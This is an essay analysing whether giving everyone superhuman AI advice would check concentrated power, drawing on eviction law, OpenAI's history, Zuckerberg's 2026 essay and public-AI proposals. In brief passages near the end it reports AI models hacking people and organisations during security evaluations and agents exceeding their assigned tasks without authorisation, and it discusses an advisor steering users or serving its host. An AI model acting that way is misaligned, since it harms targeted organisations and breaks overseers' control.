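# Giving everyone superhuman AI advice as a check on concentrated power

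## What the proposal claims and the terms needed to judge it

Universal access to superhuman AI advice is a proposal to give every person, firm and government an equally good AI advisor, so that power stays spread out once AI systems can out-think human experts. Its supporters include AI companies, some researchers and campaigners for publicly run AI. They fear that a few people will otherwise have far better AI than everyone else and use it to dominate the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, warns that if only a small group can get superintelligent advice, it may become difficult to hold that group to account.

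Supporters often illustrate the idea with lawyers, as Mark Zuckerberg does in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. A housing court case is one example. A tenant is three months behind on her rent, and her landlord, a company with several thousand flats, has filed to evict her. Her heating has been broken since November.

In the United States today, she would probably lose. *Right to Counsel*, Pollock's chapter in a 2026 guide for housing advocates, reports that on average nationally, 4% of tenants have a lawyer, compared with 83% of landlords. In most places, more than half of tenants never respond to the complaint or take part in the case. Many courts send those who do turn up into the hallway to talk first to the landlord's attorney, who often presses them to accept the landlord's terms. Disrepair can be a defence when the rent is unpaid, but Pollock cites studies in which tenants without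 a lawyer could not use it successfully.

If both sides have the same superhuman advisor, the tenant can photograph her papers and learn within a minute that the company served the notice wrongly, that the heating matters to her case, what to file by Thursday and what not to sign in the hallway. That is a large change, but the company gets advice too. It fixes the notice, files again, and redrafts the lease for next year's tenants. It also keeps some advantages that have little to do with knowing the law. Pollock points out that the landlord writes the lease, that only the tenant stands to lose a home, and that landlords' attorneys are "repeat players" who know the judges and the court staff. *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions* (Pish, 2026) summarises a study of 2,373 Massachusetts attorneys. The eviction specialists were more likely to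 work for corporate landlords, and they won more money and more completed evictions than landlords' attorneys with fewer cases. An advisor could give the tenant the specialists' know-how, but not their years of dealing with the same judges and court staff.

### Advisors and agents

A superhuman advisor is an AI system that answers questions and recommends plans better than the best human experts, but leaves any action to the user. AI safety researchers have long discussed a similar system called an "oracle". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle as a system that only answers questions, so that it can influence the world only through its user. Most companies prefer the word "superintelligence", a more demanding term that *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves for systems that outperform humanity's collective expertise in every domain.

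An agent itself carries out tasks such as negotiating or writing and running code. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) repeats the classic definition of agents as programs that operate autonomously over long periods, adapt to change, and "create and pursue goals."

The difference between an advisor and an agent matters a good deal to the tenant. With an advisor, she still has to take the morning off work, file the papers and stand up in court. An agent could file the papers for her overnight, but it could also do the same for the landlord, for each of several thousand flats. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that this creates a new kind of gap between people. Someone who runs many agents in parallel is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool, and the agents may bargain directly with one another. With advice alone, human time still limits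 both sides, though a company with a legal department has more of it.

The boundary between advisors and agents is not sharp. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent whose only actions are text. Even if such a system's only aim is accurate prediction, it has an implicit incentive to steer its users toward questions with predictable answers. The companies also plan to offer more than advice. Meta promises everyone a personal agent that works around the clock, and Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want OpenAI to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Many of the available experiments also test agents, so applying their results to advisors requires an argument for why they should carry over.

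### Power and welfare

Power here means the ability to get an outcome against opposition. This is close to Max Weber's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), of power as the probability that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The same entry describes a rival tradition, going back to Hobbes, in which power is simply the capacity to do or obtain things. *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021) adds that people also achieve things with the help of others, and that overcoming resistance differs from having power over someone.

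An advisor that teaches the tenant accounting or helps her start a business gives her more power in Hobbes's sense. But a check on concentrated power requires power in Weber's sense, which here means she can keep the flat even when the company wants her out.

A gain in welfare is different from a shift in power, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that tenants win one contested eviction in ten, and that a case takes four months and costs each side $3,000. After both sides get the advisor, cases take a week and cost almost nothing, but tenants still win one in ten. Landlords and tenants are both better off, and the balance of power between them hasn't changed. Alternatively, tenants might come to win half their cases, but with both sides fighting every point to the end and rents rising to pay for it. Power would then be more even, but welfare quite possibly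 lower.

Another objection is to the idea of "distributing" power at all. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom the Stanford entry discusses, held that power is a relation between people, not a resource that some have more of. If she was right, a scheme can distribute advisors, which are a resource, but whether this changes the power relation depends on leases, courts and everything else that sets the terms between the two sides.

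### Three ways to give everyone access

Universal access means that every person, firm and public body can use the same advisor at a price they can all afford. A website open to anyone is not enough. Sharp and colleagues distinguish structural availability (the system is offered, legal and technically within reach) from accessibility, which also depends on cost, language and digital skills. For a tenant who reads no English and has run out of phone data, the advisor is structurally available but not accessible.

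The simplest route is a central host. A host is the organisation that runs the advisor and can change, log, price or withdraw it. Malta has tried a version of this nationwide. According to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026), citizens and residents get a year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid tier, once they finish an AI literacy course from the University of Malta. OpenAI presents the deal as part of a wider programme for governments. With central hosting, users need no hardware or expertise, but the host controls the terms, such as the one-year limit in Malta.

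The second route is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters and anyone can download, run and alter them. Nobody can then withdraw the model or read its users' questions remotely. But as Sharp and colleagues note, computing power and engineering skill become the scarce inputs, which favours those who already have them. The landlord can run a hundred copies on its own servers and tune them on its own case files. The tenant will most likely use the same model through someone else's app, so a host could again withdraw it or read her questions.

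The last route is a publicly run service. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes an "inference commons", a shared pool of models and computing open to all citizens and public institutions, and compares managing it to managing an electricity grid. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models will not democratise access by themselves, and that public money must also pay for running and adapting them at publicly accountable institutions such as universities and national laboratories. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports trials in which AI public services worked on the operator's own premises within modest budgets, but the trials did not attempt to provide anything close to the best advisor in existence. A public host can also have a conflict of interest, since a tenant whose landlord is the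 city housing department may be asking one part of the government for help against another.

### AI advice in late 2026

Hosted AI advice already reaches a sizeable share of humanity. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company passing that mark at the end of July. By early December ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The quality of AI work varies by field. In software, *Superintelligence and Law* describes Anthropic's Claude Code as doing, on its own, work that usually takes skilled engineers. Legal advice has a more mixed record. The Independent reported that Lynn White, a Californian who lost an eviction case with a court-appointed attorney, appealed with the help of ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity and avoided more than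 $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. At a British university's housing clinic, Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, met a client with nine AI-assisted legal grounds. The underlying problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong. That was in April, and models have improved since. Landlords use the same tools, and LandlordZONE's *Landlords using AI cause tribunal hearing headaches* describes false information from AI in their submissions too.

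### The six premises

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that the result depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions. Giving everyone an advisor therefore works as a check on power only if six further conditions hold. A scheme's designers can influence some of them, for instance by choosing what the advisor refuses. Others depend on how contests work or on how rivals react, and good design may not be enough to make them hold.

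1. **Equal advice narrows differences in power.** The thought is that the tenant, who had no lawyer, gains more than the company that already had several. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes a cautious version of the claim: AI guidance for all parties may help even out what each knows about its legal rights in a negotiation. It would count against the premise if the stronger side's lead stayed the same or grew once both had the advisor, because money and staff let it do more with the same answer. Showing that tenants understand their rights better than before would not be enough. Contest functions, formulas that turn each side's resources into its chance of winning, make it possible to state when the lead should shrink.

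2. **The public gets an advisor close to the best in existence.** Call the most capable advisor that everyone can use at a given time the public baseline. The private lead is the amount by which someone's own AI exceeds it, in quality, speed or number of copies. (A landlord with a thousand copies of the public model has a private lead, even though the model is the same.) A large and lasting lead would count against the premise. So would a short one at the wrong moment. Two months may mean little in a rent dispute, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country could use a temporary advantage to lock up scarce minerals or file patents on an unprecedented scale, after which catching up might be practically impossible.

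3. **The advisor serves its user and not its host.** In a scenario that *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) used in an opinion study, a tenant and her landlord have each consulted generative AI, and at the courthouse an AI tool points out to the tenant why settling would suit them both. It may well be good advice. The tenant has no easy way to tell whether it is best for her or for a court with a long queue. Evidence against the premise would include answers that shift with the host's commercial or political interests, private questions that reach the other side, or a host that cuts off its critics. An advisor with aims of its own would break the premise as well, since it would serve neither party.

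4. **Refusals do not hand the advantage back to a few.** A refusal policy is the set of rules that decide which requests the advisor declines, and for whom. Some refusals are hard to object to: *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours wide access to advice but would block knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. The trouble starts when the rules have exemptions, or when rich users can run a model without the rules. Suppose the public advisor declines to draft court papers because mistakes are costly, while a professional edition drafts them for the landlord's attorneys. The premise fails if refusals like that are common in the subjects that decide who wins.

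5. **Defenders gain at least as much as attackers.** Not every user is a tenant with broken heating, and some will want to break into a hospital's computers or make a poison. The offence-defence balance describes whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. What would count against the premise is a field where the advisor raises attackers' chance of success by more than defenders can offset, or where the defence works but arrives years after the attack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers drone swarms as a possible example, since they are currently much cheaper to build and operate than to protect against. A favourable average across all fields would not settle the matter if the one bad field can kill enough people.

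6. **Wide access does not speed up a dangerous race.** When everyone has the baseline, anyone who wants an edge has to hold something better, and that could push companies and governments to spend more on private systems and test them less. Rivals may also learn from whatever a developer releases. It is possible that wide access calms the race instead, because fewer parties fear that others will shut them out. Signs against the premise would be developers cutting short their safety testing after a rival's public release, or governments answering each new public model with a larger secret programme.

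## The argument for AI for everyone, from OpenAI's launch to public AI proposals

When OpenAI's founders launched the organisation in December 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, they already believed that wide access to AI would protect people from concentrated power. People have made the argument ever since, but what they propose to share has changed. The founders talked about research that anyone could build on. OpenAI and Meta now mostly offer a product that anyone can use, and campaigners for public AI want models under democratic control.

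### OpenAI's founding promise

Sam Altman pitched the project that became OpenAI to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, under a structure that made the technology belong to the world.

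OpenAI (2015) turned this into commitments in its launch announcement. It would be a non-profit, encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several others had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release with those words on launch day, and the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) matches. The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without the condition about safety.

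The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman about the launch. Musk told him that many AIs were probably better than a small number. Altman wanted AI to make individuals more capable, and contrasted this with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, but said it would be open source, so that everyone could use it, not just Google.

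Levy then asked whether this would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman gave two answers. The first was that most humans are good, and just as they collectively contain the bad ones today, many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. The second was that a single dominant AI would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman could be right that a monopoly on powerful AI is very dangerous and still be wrong that a billion copies would police each other.

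### Alexander's objection and what he later took back

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the AI safety movement, replied the same month in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?*, which quotes the interview at length. He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even a villain, humanity would have done better than it could reasonably expect.

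Alexander worried about a race between "Dr. Good", who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run the AI on his own supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing, so openness would let the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI research.

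How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, Alexander expected many roughly equal AIs, so it would matter who holds them. In a "hard takeoff", AI would go from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks, leaving hardly any time between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody controls. Giving everyone a copy would then achieve very little.

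He also doubted that the benefits were large enough to justify the risk. A single company might dominate, but people had feared the same of Microsoft before Apple and Google outcompeted it. The rich might get better versions, but he considered that far less serious than human extinction. The government could break up a company that became dangerously strong, unless the company's AI improved too fast for the government to notice, in which case the problem is again a hard takeoff. This part of the essay is less convincing than the race argument because it relies on a competent and well-meaning government. Alexander did not discuss a government that uses AI against its own citizens.

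In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explained what he had got wrong. OpenAI's early critics, he writes, did not yet know about computing power, training and scaling. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model could be their own frontier lab. It turned out that people can use such a model "but not improve upon it". They can retrain it, he notes, for instance to help with hacking, but they can't overtake the leading labs. He now calls himself neutral on open weights. He estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by about six months, and says a model that users truly own could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He still doubts that open weights will last, because he expects governments to ban them after the first serious misuse.

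The correction weakens the objection but does not remove it. Dr. Amoral now needs a data centre as well as the plans, which rules out almost everyone, but not a careless rival company or a government in a hurry. The correction is at least as big a problem for OpenAI's original promise, because if computing power is the main constraint, publishing the science does not bring an ordinary person anywhere near the frontier.

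### From published science to a hosted product

In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by early 2017 its founders realised they would need billions of dollars a year. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far less than the billion announced at the launch. Later that year Musk and the others decided to create a for-profit entity, but then disagreed about who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others refused because they thought giving one person absolute control over OpenAI went against its mission.

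In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become "less open" as AI came closer. He explained that the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published a shortened version of this exchange while Musk was suing it and running a competitor, so it had good reason to choose passages that helped its case. Even so, the two men had privately agreed to something narrower than Altman's public promise to Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

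In 2015, OpenAI's founders wanted to distribute AI itself. An undated early mission page, from when OpenAI employed 60 researchers and engineers, uses almost the same words for a new aim, which was to ensure that "AGI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Those benefits could be new medicines, cheaper goods or a yearly cheque, which are all welcome but don't give a tenant advice on contesting an eviction.

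OpenAI also changed how it distributed its models. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that the company was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led to "iterative deployment", in which society gets to know and adapts to each new level of capability before the next one comes. By 2024 OpenAI was describing its mission in terms of widely available tools, and pointed to a free version that hundreds of millions of people used every day.

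"Available to everyone" first meant that people could copy and build on the work, and later that they could open an account. Most people could do nothing with a research paper, so an account is far more useful to them, but the host can withdraw it. OpenAI has also shown some support for the first meaning more recently. In July 2026, Alexander reports, it joined Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and over a hundred other companies in signing an open letter supporting open-weights AI, though Anthropic did not sign.

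### OpenAI's and Meta's statements of 2026

In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and he thinks the second is much better. "Democratization", the first of his five principles, calls for access to AI and also for key decisions about it to be made through democratic processes, not only by AI labs, though he doesn't name a process. Altman can also imagine periods in which OpenAI must "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that users might get less so that society can protect itself against new dangers such as engineered pathogens. It would be reckless to rule that out, but OpenAI would apparently decide for itself when such a period had begun, and it offers the public transparency about the decision rather than a say in it.

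Altman and Pachocki followed in June with *Built for broad benefit*. They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, where people first got light and water pumps and only later discovered other uses for the power. The "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth is one of three goals. Another is an automated AI researcher, and they believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The plan doesn't commit to making the personal AGI as good as the system doing the research, or to releasing it at the same time, which matters to anyone worried about private leads. They also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, so they evidently don't expect wide access to be enough for safety.

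Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, does focus mainly on access. He published a shorter memo, "Personal Superintelligence", in July 2025, according to a round-up written with AI assistance (Shimabukuro, 2026). He returned to the theme in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, which Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered in late July 2026. The 6,500-word version, *The Future is for Everyone*, came out on 10 August. Zuckerberg argues that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some of them over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He says democracies handle the same problem by letting competing interests check each other, so he would give everyone a superintelligence of their own. He supports this with examples from court cases, computer security and business. Accordingly, he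 defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits, instead of enforcing the values of the company that built the AI. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

Meta promises free versions for billions of users, an auction for those who want to pay for more computing, a private mode that Meta can't read, and "some" open-source models. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Access would not be equal, however. Zuckerberg wants the US government to see unfinished models early and potentially to have "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". He expects law enforcement and the military to have more computing than criminals and sometimes better models, and he supports export controls on chips to slow foreign labs. These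 may be sensible security measures, but they mean that he wants to balance power only among American citizens and firms, and to keep it unequal elsewhere.

Two steps in his argument need more support than he gives them. In one, Zuckerberg reasons that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, alignment with individuals must have been solved. But wide adoption only shows that people trust the agents, and people can easily trust an agent without being able to check whose interests it serves.

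The other is about AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computing capacity could become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. Under this plan, the balance of power among billions of users would depend on how a few companies divide up their computing capacity.

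### Replies to Zuckerberg

Many of the replies focused on who was making the argument. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had "struggled to keep up" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that is behind has an obvious interest in arguing that nobody should be far ahead. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about openness, a cause Masnick has written about for years, but calls him the wrong person to argue for it. He recalls that Facebook drew people from an open web into a closed service and sued a company that tried to build on top of it. Another concern is the promise of privacy. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta AI's current policies let the company train on nearly every interaction, although it recently added an incognito mode.

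All of this gives reason to doubt that Meta will keep its promises, but little reason to doubt the theory, since another host could run the same scheme. Ben Goertzel's criticism is harder to avoid. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades and has a commercial stake in it as the founder of SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services. Shimabukuro summarises his reply, *Zuck's Version of "The Future is for Everyone" Has a Few Small Issues*, in a round-up of the day's responses. Goertzel shares the stated goal but argues that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's machines and under Meta's licences, which he calls "home ownership in a company town", people gain access but Meta keeps the power.

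Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reach a similar conclusion in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank. They argue that Meta could make its users more capable while strengthening its own position. They compare the plan to the subsidised Facebook access that Zuckerberg defended in 2015 as a matter of social and economic rights. In hindsight, they write, Facebook benefited most, and UN investigators later documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. They say fast expansion with poor moderation can create the conditions for harm to spread, but they do not blame the subsidy for the violence.

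Trajano and Luyt also question who "everyone" includes. Electricity, internet connections, chips and digital skills are very unevenly spread across Southeast Asia, and a model built around other societies' languages and priorities may be of little use there even when it is available. They point to SEA-LION, a Singaporean family of models built around the region's languages, as a better example. They mention no commercial interest of their own, though people at a Singaporean university might naturally prefer regional AI to American platforms.

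Other critics focused on what Meta would keep. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, argues that superintelligence for all will never happen if Meta and the other giant data-centre operators monopolise computing, which she considers as powerful a tool of domination as secret model weights. Her objection applies directly to Zuckerberg's answer on self-improving AI. A free assistant also needs funding, and Tech Policy Press's *When an AI manifesto runs into reality* warns against one that advertisers can pay to steer its users. Zuckerberg's definition of alignment would forbid that, but his essay does not explain how the free version will pay for itself.

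Casey Newton rejects the theory more thoroughly in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Meta's rival Anthropic, finds that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta build, weaker limits on training data would help it in court against the creators of that data, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's output) would let it learn from its competitors. Newton sees little room for the voting public in Meta's "AI populism", because the company plans to spend $65 million on politics in 2026 and has set up four political action committees to fight state AI laws.

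Newton mainly objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds AI and neglects whether anyone can control it. His title comes from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family's near-monopoly on dragons kept a brutal peace until a split in the family brought civil war. Nobody in the series suggested giving everyone a dragon to make people safer. As evidence, Newton points to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked people and organisations during routine security evaluations. AI users can balance each other's power only if each AI does what its user wants. Alexander made the same point in 2015, when he could only argue from hypothetical systems.

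This counts less clearly against universal advice than against universal agents, because the systems in those incidents were acting on computer networks, and an advisor has fewer ways to cause that kind of trouble. Newton also asks what happens if the first serious harm is an engineered pandemic, or something else that leaves society no chance to learn and try again. That question applies to both advice and agents. Zuckerberg's answer on biological risk is to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge.

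By the autumn Zuckerberg was more isolated among AI executives. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all called for "pacing" AI development in September, and that Zuckerberg did not join them.

### Proposals for publicly run AI

Campaigners for public AI agree with Zuckerberg that concentration is the danger, but they mean concentration in the AI companies themselves. The Public AI Network, a non-profit, objects to AI development being controlled by a handful of unaccountable firms, according to the summary in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI White Paper*. Its remedy is public infrastructure. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) uses "infrastructure" to mean all the shared resources that make economic and social wellbeing possible, so the idea covers more than a government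 chatbot.

The best-known version is the "AI Public Option" of Bruce Schneier, a security technologist. The phrase comes from American health policy, where a public option is a government plan that competes with private insurers. Schneier on Security's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023) outlines an early version, in which the government would supply models and computing that researchers, small businesses and even large corporations could build on. The public would also get a say in questions that companies now settle themselves, such as whether to train on copyrighted work and how to license AI for policing or medicine. Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy* compares public AI to public roads and the postal service, which everyone can use. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*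 presents the public option as a counterbalance to corporate AI rather than a replacement for it.

Altman and Zuckerberg expect users with good AI to check each other and institutions, whereas Schneier expects a public provider to check the private ones, partly by setting "an implicit standard" that commercial services must surpass to compete. If it works, even people who never use the public model gain, because their own provider has to treat them better. But commercial services that surpass the standard are by definition better than the public model, so a public option of this kind sets a minimum standard for everyone while leaving room for private services to stay ahead. Anyone who wants the public to have something close to the best AI advisor would have to ask for more than Schneier does and fund it.

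Even a minimum level of AI access for everyone would be hard to pay for. Training a modern model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and running it costs money every time someone asks a question. *If open source is to win, it must go public* compares this to a library where the books are free but readers must pay a toll to search them.

Some advocates of public AI also want to regulate private AI companies. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, quotes a definition that includes both publicly owned and operated layers of the AI industry, such as cloud computing, data and models, and utility-style regulation of the private companies. That regulation could include nondiscrimination rules, which Lockwood discusses in *The national security case for public AI*, drawing on a paper by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The rules would require providers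 of AI infrastructure to serve all customers without favouritism or price discrimination, much as railways once had to. An app developer serving tenants could then rent computing on the same terms as one serving landlords, though the landlords' developer could still rent more of it.

Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, asks what would stop AI companies from moving to countries without such rules. He also thinks the railway comparison fails, because railways and coal are each useful to many customers, while a data centre is useless without chips and the chips are useless without a model. The risk that companies would leave has some force as an objection to regulation, but much less as an objection to a publicly run model, because they could not take that model with them.

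In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought another form of the argument to the US Congress with a bill to give the public 50% ownership of the largest AI companies through a $7 trillion fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would distribute shares, and with them profits and perhaps some control, but it would not by itself give anyone an advisor. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) share the senator's worry about a few billionaires deciding the future, but propose the public option instead. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where both are affiliates, quotes their definition: "publicly developed and operated AI models run by public institutions under democratic control".

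Sanders and Schneier are suspicious of how readily AI billionaires have accepted public shareholding. OpenAI, for example, proposed a "public wealth fund" in April. Its later talks about a government stake became public six days after it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in that position has political reasons to offer the state a share. Sanders and Schneier also warn against confusing public AI with "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should invest in its own AI infrastructure. They write that technology companies often use this idea as a sales pitch to governments, and that it requires public money without guaranteeing public control.

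Opposition to the public option itself comes mostly from distrust of government. *The government has no business in AI* (2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, responded to the columnist Ezra Klein's proposal the same month for a government-developed model. It cites polls in which Americans worry about AI but also doubt that the government can regulate it, and argues that an "AI.gov" would depend on the same people trusting the government to build AI.

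## Which concentrations of power wide access could check

Concentrated power can mean a landlord with better lawyers than his tenants, a company that has cornered its market, or a president with an army of robots. Giving everyone good advice might help tenants a lot but do almost nothing to stop a robot army, so a designer has to start by specifying which threat the scheme is meant to address.

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg gives three examples, from law, computer security and business. In each he compares a world where only one person or company has a superintelligence with a world where everyone does. Almost anyone would choose the second, but neither is like today's world, where nobody has a superhuman lawyer yet and some people can already afford much better lawyers than others. It is more useful to ask what holds the stronger side back today, and how much of its remaining advantage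 comes from knowing more.

### A lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even when wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, the legal system would be fairer than it is today. This is the best of his examples, because the law already limits the stronger party. A judge decides, both sides get to answer, and a rich litigant with no case can lose to a poor one. But the poor litigant often doesn't know the rules or can't afford to use them. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* points out that the side with higher legal costs may have to accept a worse settlement even if both sides know the law equally well. Cheap early advice could narrow that cost gap too.

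The effect of human lawyers gives some idea of how much people could gain from AI advice. In an older randomised experiment in New York City's housing court, *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2024), 22% of tenants with a lawyer had a final judgment against them, compared with 51% of those without. But a lawyer can also speak in court and bargain with the landlord, which tenants with only an AI advisor would have to do themselves.

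The early evidence on AI is less encouraging. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined millions of US federal civil cases and found that the share with a self-represented party rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in 2025. The growth came in simpler kinds of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in fields like patents. Results changed much less. Judges dismissed about 60% of the quickly resolved self-represented cases before the AI boom and 63% after it, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Settlements rose from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter, but simply because more people sued. Cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more filings and other court entries in their first six months, and Shah and Levy suggest that attorneys are using AI too.

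Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked at complaints written without a lawyer and flagged those whose style resembled AI writing. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others from the same period, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. A flag doesn't prove that someone used AI, and people with weak cases may be the most likely to use a chatbot. The chatbots of 2023 to 2025 were also far less capable than a superhuman lawyer, which might have told some of these people not to sue.

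Win rates don't measure how expensive someone is to fight, which is also a kind of power. According to Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, ordinary people with ChatGPT are now a costly new opponent for large law firms. A landlord who expects every tenant to fight might settle sooner. But large clients save money too. In the model in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), AI can help a company whether it does its legal work in-house or buys it from a firm.

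The stronger party can also respond outside court. After New York City gave tenants free lawyers, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years, although landlords did not seem to screen tenants more strictly. If AI advice also made evictions slower or rarer, landlords might raise rents in response.

An AI advisor also can't help tenants who never consult it. Many tenants don't respond to an eviction case, and for them it might be better to give the AI to the court. Stanford (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that helps court staff find legal errors in default judgments, which courts issue when one side doesn't respond.

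### A security expert and a business advisor for everyone

Zuckerberg's security example starts with one person who could break into almost any computer system. Attackers today face many defenders who look for the same flaws and share the fixes. If everyone had the same superhuman expert, no attacker would be the only one to know about a flaw for long. But somebody would still have to install the fix. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could make powerful institutions stop caring about people, argues that perhaps the biggest technical danger is old code at organisations without much technical skill, especially where that code controls physical infrastructure. A small water company could learn exactly what is wrong with its pumps' software but have nobody able to repair it, so an agent that rewrites the code would help it more than an advisor.

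As evidence, Zuckerberg mentions that companies have used open models to patch their systems after security incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, draws a different lesson from what appears to be the same incident. AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on each other's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised. According to the rest of the headline on Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier.

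Zuckerberg's plan also gives the government early access to new models, so part of the protection would come from the defenders' head start rather than from equal access.

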